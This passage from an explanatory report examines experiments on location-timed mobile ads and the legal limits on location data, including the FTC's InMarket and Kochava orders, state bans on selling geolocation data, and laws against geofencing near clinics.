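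The redemption rates are more convincing than the spending figures. People with a path-based offer spent $108 more in the mall than people with no offer, but they spent only $57 at the advertised store. Even if they would otherwise have spent nothing there, that leaves $51 of extra spending in other stores, which is a lot for one coupon to cause. They did stay longer, 72 minutes instead of 47. But the researchers relied partly on what shoppers reported in forms at the till and in an exit survey, and they dropped people whose forms didn't match.

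This experiment is also less about timing than it may seem, because it tested which store's offer to send to someone already in the mall. Of the four steps described earlier, it improved the choice of message and the inference behind it. It did not test whether sending the offer ten minutes earlier or later would have made a difference.

*Mobile Targeting Using Customer Trajectory Patterns* attributes part of the extra revenue to changes in people's later shopping patterns. If so, counting only the first purchase would understate the effect, as it probably did with the cinema coupons. The appendix gives a "future" redemption rate of 56% for the path-based offers and 20% for the random ones. These rates seem to come from the exit survey, which asked people whether they would like to follow such recommendations again, and people often don't do what they say they will.

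At weekends the path-based offers still did best, but they became less effective at raising spending across the mall, while random offers became more effective. Ghose, Li and Liu (2015), in *Digitizing Offline Shopping Behavior Towards Mobile Marketing*, an earlier conference paper on the experiment, suggested that a closely targeted ad may narrow people's focus and reduce impulse buying. Somebody who would have wandered past ten shops might go straight to one, which is good for the store that sent the offer but may be bad for the others and for a mall that earns money from all of them.

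The researchers tried to detect this difference in shoppers' states of mind. In one version of the analysis, they counted people as focused if they were walking more slowly than their own average when the offer arrived, and as exploring if they were walking faster. The measure is crude, since someone may walk slowly because they are looking at their phone or pushing a pram. Still, it shows how a system can treat two people outside the same shop differently.

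The people a shopper is with may also affect how well an offer works. In *Nudging Mobile Customers with Real-Time Social Dynamics*, Ghose, Li and Liu (2020) used movement data to infer shoppers' social context, and ran another randomised experiment in a mall to compare responses to offers across these contexts. Ghose told CKGSB, a Chinese business school, in an interview that people tend to spend a little more with friends, who don't know their exact income. An advertiser could use that to send offers when people would be embarrassed to look poor. Such offers are harder to describe as a relief than a film on a crowded train.

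### When a well-aimed offer puts people off

Mall shoppers' satisfaction scores rose with better targeting, and those who received a random offer were less satisfied than those who received nothing. This fits Ghose's argument to AdExchanger that people receive too many ads because companies know too little about them. His solution was more data sharing, so that companies can send fewer, more relevant offers.

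But an offer can also be so well targeted that it puts people off. Psychologists use the term "reactance" for the resistance people feel when they think somebody is limiting their freedom to choose. A discount on your favourite coffee as you walk past the café may be convenient, or it may make you wonder how the company knew.

A European fashion retailer's app provides some weak evidence from real purchases. In late 2016 it sent the same discount to customers within 100 metres of a shop and, a week later, to customers inside. Of the 73 people who received it inside, 14 bought the advertised kind of product, compared with 11 of 73 similar customers outside. Customers who usually spent little on such products seemed to respond better inside, while bigger spenders responded better outside. The numbers are very small, and people already in a shop are more likely to be planning to buy.

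A clearer result came from an online experiment in which nearly 300 students, randomly divided into three groups, shopped for an imaginary dinner. One group received a notification outside the supermarket offering 25% off one of four red wines, another received it on the way to the wine section, and the third received none. Among students with little interest in wine, an estimated 86% chose the advertised bottle if the notification came inside and 51% if it came outside. Among those most interested in wine, the figures were 68% and 74%, a difference that chance could explain. Answers about how intrusive the ad felt followed a similar pattern, which suggests that an offer matching both a person's location and their interests can feel like pressure.

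Everyone in that experiment had to buy a wine, so it measured which bottle people chose, not whether the ad led to a purchase they wouldn't otherwise have made. The students also rated the ad after choosing, so some may have called it intrusive because they had already decided against the wine. The mall experiment is better evidence on sales, but its satisfaction scores came from people who had agreed to give personal details in exchange for free Wi-Fi and who may mind being tracked less than most.

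### How far the results apply elsewhere

A small group of researchers ran most of these experiments. Luo and Fang worked on both the cinema coupons and the subway ads, and Ghose worked on the subway ads and the mall offers. Much of the evidence comes from a few large cities in Asia. Ghose has also worked with a much wider sample of 3,500 retailers in 374 German cities and towns, but that work was about how large a discount to offer at different distances from a store, so we can learn little from it about crowding or mood.

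The researchers warn against assuming that the effect holds in every crowd. Andrews points out that subway passengers are mostly among strangers and have little else to do, while people in a crowded restaurant or stadium can pay attention to their friends or a game. Fang adds in the INFORMS press release that people in Hong Kong and in a college town may perceive the same crowding differently.

Most of the products were cheap as well. People can decide on a cinema ticket or a video service in a minute, and a mistake costs them little. A crowded train may be a much better time to sell a film than a mortgage. The mall sold more expensive things, including jewellery and electronics, but the shoppers had already come to spend money.

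The subway result may also overstate the effect because of which experiments get done and published. Researchers needed a telecom company to send the messages and count the phones, and such a company has a commercial interest in showing that its location data are valuable. It can choose what to test and which researchers to work with. Journals also tend to prefer surprising results, and finding that people buy more in crowded trains is more surprising than finding that crowding makes no difference. None of this shows that the subway result is wrong. But effects often shrink when someone repeats a study, as they did with construal-level theory, so it is reasonable to expect a smaller effect if the subway experiment is repeated.

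Andrews and colleagues made their data available, so other researchers can check the analysis. Repeating the experiment is harder because it requires another phone company willing to text its customers on the train. The Qingdao study is the closest thing here to a later test. It had a much larger sample, but its researchers sent no ads. They confirmed that people use their phones more in a crowd, but the increase in shopping was small and disappeared in one of their checks.

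## Consent rules for location advertising: InMarket, Kochava and phone permission prompts

The phone companies and the mall in these experiments could already see where people were, but most advertisers depend on apps for location data. Before a phone shares its location with an app, it shows a box asking the user for permission, usually with a line from the developer explaining why the app wants it. In the United States, the main legal dispute about location advertising has been over whether people who tap "allow" know what they are agreeing to.

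### A shopping list that reported its user's location

InMarket Media, a Texas company, has used phone locations to deliver ads since about 2010. It collects the locations through a software development kit (SDK), ready-made code that developers build into their apps. InMarket put the SDK into two apps of its own: CheckPoints, which rewards people for tasks such as scanning products in a shop, and ListEase, which keeps shopping lists. The developers of more than 300 other apps included it in return for a share of the advertising revenue.

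According to *Court case on InMarket Media*, the compliance company Clym's copy of the FTC's complaint, people had downloaded the other developers' apps onto more than 390 million devices since 2017, and about 100 million devices a year had sent InMarket their location. A moving phone could send its coordinates every few seconds, while a stationary one sent almost nothing. Because InMarket pooled the data from all the apps, it could work out when somebody arrived at a shop and when they left. It kept these records for up to five years.

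InMarket sorted people into nearly 2,000 audience lists, using the places they had visited and information it had bought from other companies. The FTC gave "parents of preschoolers", "Christian church goers" and "wealthy and not healthy" as examples. InMarket might put someone who had visited a car dealership on a list of likely car buyers. This is behavioural advertising based on where people have been rather than which web pages they have viewed.

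InMarket also offered context-triggered ads. An advertiser could have a geofence set up around a shop, and when a phone reported a position inside it, the app showed a push notification with an ad. In the complaint's example, a person within 200 metres of a pharmacy gets an ad for toothpaste or cold medicine. The innermost zone in the cinema experiment also had a 200-metre radius, but the complaint includes no figures on whether people bought the advertised products.

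For both kinds of advertising, InMarket needed users to share their location. From at least 2017 to 2020, it told iPhone users of its CheckPoints app that sharing their location would earn them extra points for walking into shops. It told ListEase users that sharing would help them remember the items on their list in the store. Neither permission screen mentioned that InMarket would use the data for targeted advertising or combine it with data from other apps and companies. The privacy policy did mention targeted advertising, but the permission screens didn't link to it. The Record's *FTC settles second case with geolocation data broker in two weeks* quotes the FTC's complaint that the prompts "do not inform consumers of the apps' data collection and use practices".

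The explanations were true, but they misled people. A reminder to buy milk as you walk into a supermarket is a message triggered by location, so somebody who wants it has a good reason to tap "allow". But the phone's permission setting only controls whether the app gets the location data. The app's developer then decides what to do with it, including whether to use it for ads.

Users of the other developers' apps had even less chance of understanding. One photo-editing app said it would use location to provide rewards and discounts when people visited its retail partners. InMarket's contracts told developers to obey the law and have a privacy policy, but didn't require them to obtain informed consent. InMarket also didn't tell developers that it would combine their users' locations with purchased data, so even a conscientious developer couldn't have written an accurate prompt. The FTC's *InMarket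 Media LLC; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2024) concluded that contract terms alone do not protect people's privacy.

The FTC charged InMarket with unfairly collecting location data through its own and third-party apps, keeping the data too long, and deceiving its users. InMarket denied wrongdoing but agreed to settle in January 2024.

### What InMarket had to change

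The FTC's *Decision and Order* requires affirmative express consent to be "freely given, specific, informed, and unambiguous" and to follow a disclosure that is difficult to miss. The disclosure must state what kinds of data the company will collect and why, and link to pages explaining who receives the data and how to withdraw consent. The company can't bury it in a privacy policy or terms of service. Closing or muting a piece of content doesn't count as consent, and neither does tapping a button in an interface that substantially impairs the user's choice.

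In its own apps, InMarket must keep a record of each person's consent and remind people every six months that it is collecting their location. People must be able to withdraw consent as easily as they gave it. InMarket may not make an app worse to punish people who refuse, although it can withhold a feature that needs the data to work. Someone who refuses to share their location with ListEase would lose the reminder in the supermarket but should keep the shopping list.

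The order sets a looser standard for location data from other developers' apps, accepting specific consent to collection, use and sale where affirmative express consent isn't available. InMarket must still assess each of these suppliers every year and stop using location data if it can't confirm that people consented.

Two of the order's prohibitions apply even if the user agrees. InMarket may not sell or license precise location data, a ban the FTC had never imposed before. It also may not use visits to sensitive locations to target people or sort them into audiences. Sensitive locations include reproductive health clinics, cancer doctors' offices, places of worship, union offices and protests. The order does not cover data that only place a person within a radius of at least 1,850 feet (about 560 metres). An ad for everyone in a large postcode is therefore unaffected, while the 200-metre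 pharmacy ad needs consent.

The order imposed no fine, but each violation over the next 20 years could cost InMarket up to $51,744.

InMarket's business seems to have changed less than these terms suggest. In *InMarket & The FTC*, its chief executive, Todd Morris, told advertisers that the agreement did not change how its advertising worked. He wrote that the company had never been in the business of selling precise locations and that the ban covered only data leaving InMarket. He added that the company had already rewritten its own apps' permission screens in autumn 2022, and that partners responsible for about 84% of the ads in its network had now made the required updates.

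According to the company, the wording on the screens changed. Morris did not say how many people agreed after seeing the new wording, which would be better evidence of whether the old wording had misled people. If far fewer agreed, many of the earlier permissions probably rested on a misunderstanding. If the rate hardly changed, people may not have minded the advertising, or they may have tapped through the new screen without reading it.

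InMarket's location-triggered ads later affected where the company could be sued. Two Massachusetts residents filed a proposed class action alleging that InMarket had collected their locations without informed consent, through apps such as those of CVS and Dunkin'. InMarket, which is based in Texas, argued that a Massachusetts court had no authority over it. In *Memorandum and Order on Defendant's Motion to Dismiss the Amended Complaint*, Judge Kobick (2025) disagreed and let the case proceed, though the court hasn't yet decided whether the allegations are true. A court in the same district had earlier found that it had no authority over another broker, X-Mode, because X-Mode had only collected people's data and sold it elsewhere. InMarket had allegedly also sent ads to people in Massachusetts, including ads triggered near local shops. A company that acts on a person's location may therefore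 be easier to sue where that person lives than one that only sells the data.

### Kochava and the people who had never heard of it

Kochava, a data broker in Idaho, was further removed from phone users than InMarket. It obtained location data from app developers and other companies and sold access to the data. The FTC sued Kochava in August 2022, arguing that the sales were unfair because buyers could trace people to clinics, places of worship and shelters.

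The U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho's May 2023 *Memorandum Decision and Order* summarises the FTC's account. Kochava's data bank contained about 94 billion coordinates a month from 35 million daily users, or roughly one reading per phone every fifteen minutes. Each reading came with a mobile advertising ID, a code that lets companies recognise the same phone over time. Buyers could see where a phone had been during the past week but not its current location.

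Data like these can help an advertiser choose when to show an ad, because people have routines. A buyer who sees that somebody leaves a gym at about seven on Tuesdays could schedule an ad for ten past seven without tracking them that evening. The data would not help with an offer that has to arrive when it starts to rain.

The judge, B. Lynn Winmill, dismissed the first complaint but let the FTC amend it. A practice is unfair under the FTC Act only if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that people can't reasonably avoid and that its benefits don't outweigh. The FTC had alleged only that buyers could use the data to harm people, and Winmill required it to allege that they were likely to do so.

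He accepted that a loss of privacy could be an injury by itself, but he found this one not severe enough. The data showed places, so a buyer had to infer anything private. Someone who visited an oncology clinic twice might have cancer, but might instead have a relative with cancer or sell medical equipment. Much of the information was available by other lawful means, such as watching somebody in the street, and the FTC hadn't said how many people were affected.

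The first of these reasons is weaker for advertising than for some other uses, because an advertiser can send an ad based on a guess, and an ad for cancer treatment can upset the patient's sister as much as the patient. The second also seems weak, because following one person down a street takes hours, while a broker can track millions of people at almost no extra cost.

The FTC conceded that people had consented to the original apps collecting their locations. Winmill still found it plausible that they couldn't have avoided the injury, because they didn't know that Kochava, a company they had never heard of, would combine the data with an identifier and sell it.

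In June 2023 the FTC filed a broader complaint, alleging that Kochava also sold named profiles of more than 300 million people, with up to 300 pieces of information on each. It alleged that another product showed activity in over 275,000 apps, which could reveal that somebody used a Muslim prayer app or an app for monitoring cancer. Kochava strongly denied that customers could buy and link all this, and asked for sanctions against the FTC. The U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho refused the request in November 2023 (*Memorandum Decision and Order*, 2023).

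The FTC's case against Kochava survived the next motion to dismiss. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2024), the FTC had now given real examples of harm from the sale of similar data, and it didn't need to show that Kochava's own data had caused that harm. The alleged inferences were also more reliable, because daily use of an app for managing cancer treatment is stronger evidence about a person than two visits to a clinic.

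The parties settled before trial, so no court decided whether the FTC's account was true. The FTC announced the settlement in May 2026, after a 2–0 vote, and the judge entered it on 25 June. By then a subsidiary, Collective Data Solutions, had taken over Kochava's data brokerage. The *Stipulated Order for Injunction and Other Relief* (U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho, 2026) applies to both companies and differs from the InMarket order in several ways.

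| | InMarket (2024) | Kochava (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Selling precise location data from ordinary places | Forbidden, even with consent | Allowed if the company confirms consent |
| Data about sensitive locations | No audiences or targeting, even with consent | No sale or disclosure, with an exception for services people request |
| Using precise location data for its own advertising | Allowed with consent, except for sensitive locations | Allowed with consent |
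| Examples of sensitive locations | Cancer doctors' offices, places of worship, union offices, protests | Medical facilities, places of worship, schools, military sites |
| Length of the order | 20 years | 10 years |

Three former federal officials criticised the Kochava order in the Yale Journal on Regulation's *FTC's Kochava Settlement Advances Data Privacy Enforcement*. They pointed out that it bans the sale of sensitive location data but not their use, whereas the FTC's 2024 order against X-Mode had banned both. A broker could therefore sort people into groups by the clinics they visit and decide which ads they see, without giving anyone the underlying data. This is a real gap, but it is narrower than it first appears. Kochava's subsidiary also has to stop using suppliers' location data if it can't confirm that people consented, so the gap mostly concerns people who did agree. (The officials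 also write that the order dropped schools and childcare from the list of sensitive locations, but it still covers them.)

The FTC's leadership changed from Democratic to Republican between the two settlements, but its basic position on consent did not. Andrew Ferguson, who became chairman between the settlements, wrote in 2024 that the FTC Act prohibits collecting and selling precise location data without consent, as quoted by the law firm Proskauer (2026). He had objected, however, to how far some of the earlier orders went.

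### When the user asks for the service

Under the exception in the Kochava order, a company can sell or disclose data about a visit to a sensitive location only if it meets three conditions. It must have a direct relationship with the person the data relate to, it must have that person's affirmative express consent, and it must use the data to provide a service that the person directly requested.

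A data broker will rarely qualify, because most people have never dealt with one, but an AI assistant easily could. Suppose somebody leaving a hospital asks an assistant to find an open pharmacy, and the assistant sends their location to a mapping company. The person is using the assistant directly and has asked for the search, so all three conditions would be met if they had also agreed, on a clear, separate screen, to share their location for this purpose.

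Sending the same location to a drug company so it could bid to show an ad would be much harder to defend, because the user asked for a pharmacy and finding one doesn't require the company's bid. The difficult case is a sponsored pharmacy at the top of the results. The user requested a list of pharmacies, and the assistant needed the location to produce it, but it is unclear from the order whether a paid ranking is part of the requested service. ListEase raised a similar problem when it used the same permission for reminders and ads.

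The Kochava order binds only Kochava and its subsidiary, but X-Mode's order contains the same exception, so the FTC may well use it again. An assistant's developer might not need the exception, because under Kochava's terms a company that kept the location to itself and chose the ad in-house would not be selling or disclosing anything. InMarket's stricter terms would bar that company from using a visit to a cancer doctor to target an ad, even if the user had agreed.

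Both orders also depend on definitions of location data, but an assistant can learn about someone's situation without location data. If a user types the name of the clinic where they are waiting, that might count as data revealing a precise location, but a message saying they have just been diagnosed with cancer would not, even though an advertiser would learn far more from it than from coordinates.

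### State bans on selling location data

Most state privacy laws treat precise location as sensitive data, and many require consent before a company uses it. In 2026 several states banned its sale even with consent. Both chambers of Virginia's legislature passed a ban unanimously, and the governor signed it in April (EPIC, *Virginia Governor Signs Bill Banning Sale of Precise Location Data*, 2026). Virginia had previously let companies process this data with a person's informed consent (Proskauer, *Virginia Expands VCDPA with Ban on Sale of Precise Consumer Geolocation Data*, 2026). Since 1 July companies may not sell it or offer it for sale, whatever notice or choice they give people (Mondaq, *From Opt In to Ban*).

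Virginia was the third state to ban the sale of geolocation data. Bloomberg Law's *Virginia Joins Oregon, Maryland With Geolocation Data Sale Ban* (2026) reports that Maryland's ban took effect in 2025 and Oregon's in January 2026. By the time of the Kochava settlement, Connecticut had also adopted a ban, the latest state to do so according to Proskauer. Connecticut must also set up a website by July 2028, modelled on California's, where residents can ask registered data brokers to delete their data with a single request. Lawmakers in California and Massachusetts, among other states, have proposed similar bans.

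The reach of these bans depends on how each state defines "precise location" and "sale". Virginia defines precise location as a position within a radius of 1,750 feet (about 530 metres), according to Regulatory Oversight (2026). It defines a sale as an exchange of personal data for money, while Maryland and Oregon also count exchanges for anything else of value, according to Hunton's *Virginia Bans Sale of Geolocation Data* (2026). If a weather app gave its users' locations to an analytics company in return for free software, that could be a sale in Maryland but not in Virginia.

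None of these definitions clearly covers the pharmacy ad. A pharmacy can pay an advertising company to message everyone within 200 metres without learning who they are. The pharmacy is buying an ad, and the location data stay with the advertising company. But if an app developer passes locations to the advertising company and gets a share of the revenue, as InMarket's partners did, a regulator might call that a sale. The answer could depend on how the two companies write their contract.

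These laws therefore put more pressure on companies that buy location data than on those that collect it from their own users. A company that makes phones, a large app or a widely used AI assistant can collect the data, draw inferences from it and show the ads itself. If the bans work as written, some location advertising may move to these companies instead of disappearing.

### What people chose when their phones asked

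Apple and Google changed phone location permissions well before most of these rules took effect. In September 2019, Apple's iOS 13 for iPhones stopped offering permanent location access in an app's first request. People could share their location once, share it while using the app, or refuse. Apps could ask for permanent access later, and the phone showed people maps of where apps had tracked them in the background. Android 10, released the same month, also let people share their location with an app only while using it. Over the next two years, both systems began letting people share only an approximate location.

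Timed advertising relies heavily on background access to location. A shopping app that can read location only while it is open can't detect that a user is walking past a pharmacy with the phone in a pocket. A person who chooses "while using the app" therefore blocks most location-triggered notifications, perhaps without thinking about ads.

Many people seem to have stopped sharing their location with apps they weren't using. Digiday, a trade publication, reported in January 2020 that 80% of iPhone users who had updated to iOS 13 had stopped all background tracking, in a sample tracked by Location Sciences, a company that checks location data for advertisers. The head of Teemo, which made software for collecting locations, told Digiday that often fewer than half of users now agreed to share their location when an app wasn't in use, compared with nearly all of them three years earlier. These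 figures suggest a large drop in the location data available to advertisers, but they are the companies' own, have no comparison group, and don't measure whether people bought less.

The InMarket order requires the company to send people a reminder every six months, unless their phones already remind them about location collection or limit it by default for apps they rarely use.

Apple's better-known change came in April 2021, when iOS 14.5 began requiring apps to ask before tracking a person's activity across other companies' apps and websites. Most people did not agree, although estimates varied widely. Flurry, an analytics company, estimated that in the first weeks about 4% of daily users in the United States and 12% worldwide had agreed. AppsFlyer, which measures app advertising, reported rates of around 40% among people who saw the request. The two companies were counting different people,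 since anyone who has set their phone to refuse all such requests never sees one.

Apple's tracking prompt covers only some uses of location. Apple's definition of tracking includes sharing a phone's location with a data broker, so an app that supplied this data to Kochava would have to show the prompt. But an app that uses its own location permission to send its own ad when someone is near a shop doesn't have to show it, because the app isn't tracking anyone across other companies' apps.

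In February 2022, Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, predicted that Apple's changes would cost it about $10 billion in revenue that year, but Meta opposed the changes and had a reason to stress the damage. *Estimating the Value of Offsite Data to Advertisers on Meta* (Wernerfelt, Tuchman and colleagues, 2022) provides better evidence, from experiments covering more than 70,000 advertisers. For randomly chosen users, Meta targeted ads without using data on what people bought on other companies' sites. By comparing people who could see the ads with people who could not, the researchers estimated that losing these data raised the typical cost of gaining one extra customer by 37%, from about $44 to $60. The experiments measured the ads' incremental effect, which most of the location experiments did not, but they tested the value of data about past purchases, not location or timing.

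Even this prompt did not stop all tracking. *Goodbye Tracking?* (Kollnig, Shuba and colleagues, 2022) compared 1,759 iPhone apps before and after Apple introduced it. Apple blocked apps from reading the phone's advertising ID without permission, but the apps contained about as many tracking tools as before. The researchers also found a few apps using a shared identifier, derived from other characteristics of the phone, that can replace the advertising ID.

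*Privacy Regulation and Online Advertising* (Goldfarb and Tucker, 2011) compared how well online ads worked before and after European countries adopted privacy rules that restricted online tracking, using countries outside Europe as a comparison. It drew on surveys of 3.3 million people about 9,596 banner campaigns. Each campaign had randomly shown its ad to some visitors and not to others, and the survey asked both groups how likely they were to buy the product. In Europe, the ads became about 65% less effective at raising people's stated intention to buy.

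The random assignment makes it unlikely that the ads reached more interested customers in one place than in another. But the countries adopted their laws for their own reasons, and something else about European advertising might have changed at the same time. Such a change is less likely because Europeans who visited websites outside Europe, where the rules did not apply, responded to ads much as before. Another limitation is that the study measured intentions, not purchases.

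The loss was greatest on general sites such as news pages, and for small, plain ads. An advertiser can match an ad to a website about cars, but it can infer little about a reader's interests from a news page. Location ads might suffer less from a loss of browsing history, because standing outside a shop is already a strong sign of interest. If so, they would suffer more from a loss of location data. No experiment discussed here tested either prediction.

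### Shoppers in front of a hidden camera

All these prompts require a phone with a screen and one owner who can answer. Pervasive advertising also uses sensors in shared places, where there may be no practical way to ask for consent. Cadillac Fairview, a Canadian property company, put cameras inside the digital directories at 12 of its shopping malls. When somebody looked up a shop, software estimated their age and gender from their face.

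In October 2020, the privacy commissioners of Canada, Alberta and British Columbia found that Cadillac Fairview had broken the law by using mall maps to analyse shoppers' faces without valid consent. The company replied that it had kept the images only briefly, hadn't tried to identify anyone, and had put stickers on the mall doors that referred people to its privacy policy. The commissioners decided that shoppers would not expect a mall map to analyse their faces, and that the stickers were not enough. They also found that a contractor had stored about five million numerical representations of faces, which Cadillac Fairview said it hadn't known about.

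The company could have asked for consent on the directory screens, but a child or friend standing with the user might also have been in view of the camera. The commissioners said the company should get express consent or not use the technology. The company had already switched the cameras off in 2018 in response to the investigation. But it refused to promise that it would get express consent if it started again, and the federal commissioner had no power to fine it.

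The finding was about collecting facial data, and the company was not accused of using that data to time ads. The finding matters for timed advertising because some of the most useful signals involve other people. The system in Bauer and Spiekermann's ice-cream example would need to count everyone in front of a screen. An assistant in a kitchen speaker might hear a visitor say they are cold or hungry, though only the speaker's owner has consented.

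### Agreeing to ads without agreeing to the moment

Suppose a ListEase user reads a clear disclosure and agrees to receive ads based on location. InMarket may then send an ad when the user passes a pharmacy on a quiet afternoon, or when the user is hurrying there at eleven at night to get medicine for a sick child. The disclosure has to say why InMarket collects the data, and "targeted advertising" describes both ads. It doesn't have to say what will trigger an ad, and the reminder six months later only has to tell the user that the collection is continuing and how to turn it off.

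A subway passenger who had agreed to offers based on their location would likewise have agreed, on paper, to offers sent on the most crowded trains. They might have answered differently if the phone company had told them it planned to wait until their train was packed.

The consent rules affected the timing of ads indirectly, because advertisers could not react to someone walking past a shop if that person had refused background location access. But for people who agreed, the rules mostly governed who could collect and sell the data, and left advertisers free to choose when to show an ad.

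A company could ask for more detailed permission, for example by letting people accept offers near supermarkets but not pharmacies, or at lunchtime but not at night. The FTC's definition requires consent to be "specific", and a regulator could try to interpret that as including consent to the place or time that triggers an ad, but neither order does so. The clearest limit on timing in either order is the ban on InMarket targeting people because they are at a sensitive location, which applies even if they consented. Several states had already passed similar limits on advertising near clinics in 2023.

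## Bans on advertising triggered near clinics

Copley Advertising, a one-man company in Brookline, Massachusetts, began aiming ads at women in clinic waiting rooms eight years before the state limits on advertising triggered near clinics. Courthouse News reports that the company mainly sold marketing to retailers. Copley reached the women with the same tool that shops use to send coupons to passers-by.

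### A clinic visit and a month of ads

*The Data Broker Caught Running Anti-Abortion Ads* (Sherman, 2022) describes the campaign, drawing on the settlement that ended the case. In 2015 Copley worked for Bethany Christian Services, an evangelical adoption agency, and for RealOptions, a network of anti-abortion pregnancy centres in California. For Bethany, Copley set up geofences around clinics in New York City, Columbus, Richmond, St. Louis and Pittsburgh. When a phone crossed one, Copley "tagged" it, and for up to 30 days its owner saw ads with titles such as "You Have Choices" and "You're Not Alone". Tapping an ad opened a page about pregnancy options and a live chat with a "pregnancy support specialist". According to Courthouse News, Copley also set up geofences near methadone clinics, which treat opioid addiction.

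An ad in the waiting room may reach a woman minutes before she acts on a decision, but an ad shown three weeks later will often reach her long after she has acted. Most of Copley's 30 days of advertising therefore had little to do with reaching women at the moment of decision. It was more like InMarket's audience lists, which also relied on where people had been.

Copley's own figures are weak evidence of whether the ads worked. Fortune (2016) cites a report by the news site Rewire that one client had reached 800,000 women aged 18 to 24, of whom 2,000 clicked, or one in 400. The waiting rooms in a few cities are unlikely to have held that many young women, so the figure probably includes women reached elsewhere. Copley's owner, John Flynn, also offered colleges and high schools as targets in his sales presentation, according to MediaPost's *Company Settles Probe Over Geotargeted Anti-Abortion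 Ads*. Nobody compared the women who saw the ads with similar women who didn't, so the campaign's effect on their decisions is unknown.

Maura Healey, the Massachusetts attorney general, challenged Copley under Chapter 93A, the state's general ban on unfair or deceptive business practices. According to Kelley Drye's *"Geofencing" and Health-Related Targeted Advertising*, Healey objected to Copley tracking people near or inside medical facilities, disclosing their location to advertisers, and targeting them with potentially unwanted ads based on guesses about their health, all without their consent. Copley had not run such a campaign in Massachusetts, so Healey was arguing that it would be illegal to run one there.

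Copley settled in April 2017, promising not to geofence the area within 250 feet (76 metres) of any medical centre in Massachusetts to infer anybody's health or treatment. The promise did not cover pharmacies in shops, even those that give vaccinations. Copley and Flynn denied any wrongdoing, and Flynn told MediaPost that the state had singled them out for exercising free speech. Because they settled, no court ruled on his argument or Healey's. Her theory relied on the lack of consent, which left open whether Copley could lawfully have targeted people who had agreed to location-based ads.

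The settlement bound one company in one state. Jezebel describes ads that Veritas, an anti-abortion group, aimed at people who had entered Planned Parenthood clinics in Wisconsin. One began "Took the first pill at the clinic?" and suggested it might not be too late to save the pregnancy. Patients usually take the two drugs in a medication abortion a day or two apart, so the ad had to reach them in between. It promoted "abortion reversal", which Jezebel calls medically unproven and even dangerous.

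### Washington's ban, clause by clause

In April 2023, ten months after the US Supreme Court ended the constitutional right to abortion, the Washington State Legislature passed the My Health My Data Act. Slater, Lamont and Rice (2023) explain in *The Washington State 'My Health, My Data' Act* that one aim was to protect people seeking reproductive or gender-affirming care from harassment through geofenced ads. The act's one-sentence geofence ban took effect that July, eight months before most of the act.

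The ban applies to "any person", which is defined to include companies, partnerships and individuals but not government agencies. A county health department could therefore send an overdose warning to phones around a methadone clinic, while a charity sending the same warning might break the law.

Around a small clinic, the act's 2,000-foot boundary covers about fifty times the area covered by the Copley settlement. But the act doesn't count a larger boundary as a geofence, so an advertiser could draw one at 2,100 feet and still reach everybody in the clinic. The ads would also reach many people who only live or work nearby, which makes the method more expensive and less revealing.

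The ban applies only if the place inside the boundary provides in-person health care services, which the act defines as any service to "assess, measure, improve, or learn about" a person's health. Slater and colleagues think this could include gyms and shops that contain a pharmacy.

Drawing a boundary around such a place is legal in itself. The act forbids three uses of it:

1. identifying or tracking people who are seeking health care;
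2. collecting health data from them;
3. sending them messages or ads related to their health data or to health care.

A campaign like Copley's would probably break all three rules. The third doesn't require the person to still be inside the boundary when the message arrives, so it could cover ads shown weeks later. The first two apply even if nobody sends an ad, and the act defines "collect" to include inferring. The ban therefore restricts sensing and inference as well as the decision to send a message.

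In the FTC's example of an ad sent within 200 metres of a pharmacy, much depends on the product. Cold medicine clearly relates to health care, because the act counts buying medication as a health care service. Toothpaste is less clear, because the Washington State Attorney General's Office (2025) advises in *Protecting Washingtonians' Personal Health Data and Privacy* that information about buying toiletries is ordinarily not health data. But the toothpaste advertiser might still break the second rule, because a person's precise location counts as health data if it could reasonably indicate an attempt to get health services or supplies. Slater and colleagues point out that this is true whether or not anyone uses the location to infer such an attempt.

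As worded, the geofence ban applies even if the person consents. Other sections of the act let companies collect health data if the person consents or if they need the data for a service the person has requested. They also let companies sell health data with a signed authorisation that expires after a year. The geofence section has none of these exceptions, and the legislature probably left them out deliberately, since it included them elsewhere.

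A violation of the act also violates Washington's Consumer Protection Act, so both the attorney general and private individuals can sue. A successful plaintiff can recover actual damages and legal costs, and a court can triple the damages, up to $25,000. But the law firm Arnold & Porter (2025) notes that the plaintiff must prove causation and damages as well as the violation. The Consumer Protection Act also requires an injury to "business or property", and Slater and colleagues think the courts will have to decide whether a violation is enough without further harm. That could be a serious obstacle for a woman who was frightened by an ad in a waiting room but lost no money. Illinois's biometric privacy law, by contrast, sets damages of $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one.

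### New York, Connecticut and Nevada

Three other states adopted similar bans. The table compares their main terms with Washington's and with the Copley settlement.

| Rule | Boundary | Places | Forbidden purposes | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copley settlement | 250 feet | Massachusetts medical centres, except shop pharmacies | Inferring health or treatment | Massachusetts, against Copley and Flynn |
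| Washington | 2,000 feet | Providers of in-person health care | Tracking people seeking care, collecting health data, sending health-related messages | Attorney general and injured individuals |
| New York | 1,850 feet | Health care facilities other than one's own | Sending digital ads, building profiles, inferring health | State only |
| Connecticut | 1,750 feet | Mental, reproductive and sexual health facilities | Tracking people, collecting data or sending notifications about their health data | Attorney general |
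| Nevada | 1,750 feet | Providers of in-person health care services or products | Much the same as Washington | State only |

Connecticut's list of places is the shortest. The text in Counsel Stack's *Conn. Gen. Stat. § 42-526* (2023) does not cover a general cancer clinic, and it covers a methadone clinic only if the clinic counts as a mental health facility. Nevada's ban, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *Nev. Rev. Stat. § 603A.540* (2023), is closer to Washington's. But BCLP, a law firm, notes that Nevada treats personal data as health data only if a company uses it to identify somebody's health status. A toothpaste advertiser that did not infer anything about people's health would face less legal risk there than in Washington.

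New York's rule is narrower than Washington's in that it lets a hospital geofence its own building and gives individuals no right to sue. It is broader in that it forbids using a geofence to send digital ads on any subject to people in somebody else's facility. Rivkin Radler's *New York and Connecticut Prohibit Geofencing near Health Care Facilities* mentions reports of personal injury lawyers advertising to patients in emergency rooms. In Washington, a lawyer could argue that an ad about accident claims isn't related to health care, but that argument would not help in New York.

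New York State also defines a health care facility to include the building it is in. A shopping mall with a walk-in clinic might therefore count as a health care facility, and location-based offers like those Ghose, Li and Liu tested might be illegal throughout the mall.

### Few signs of enforcement

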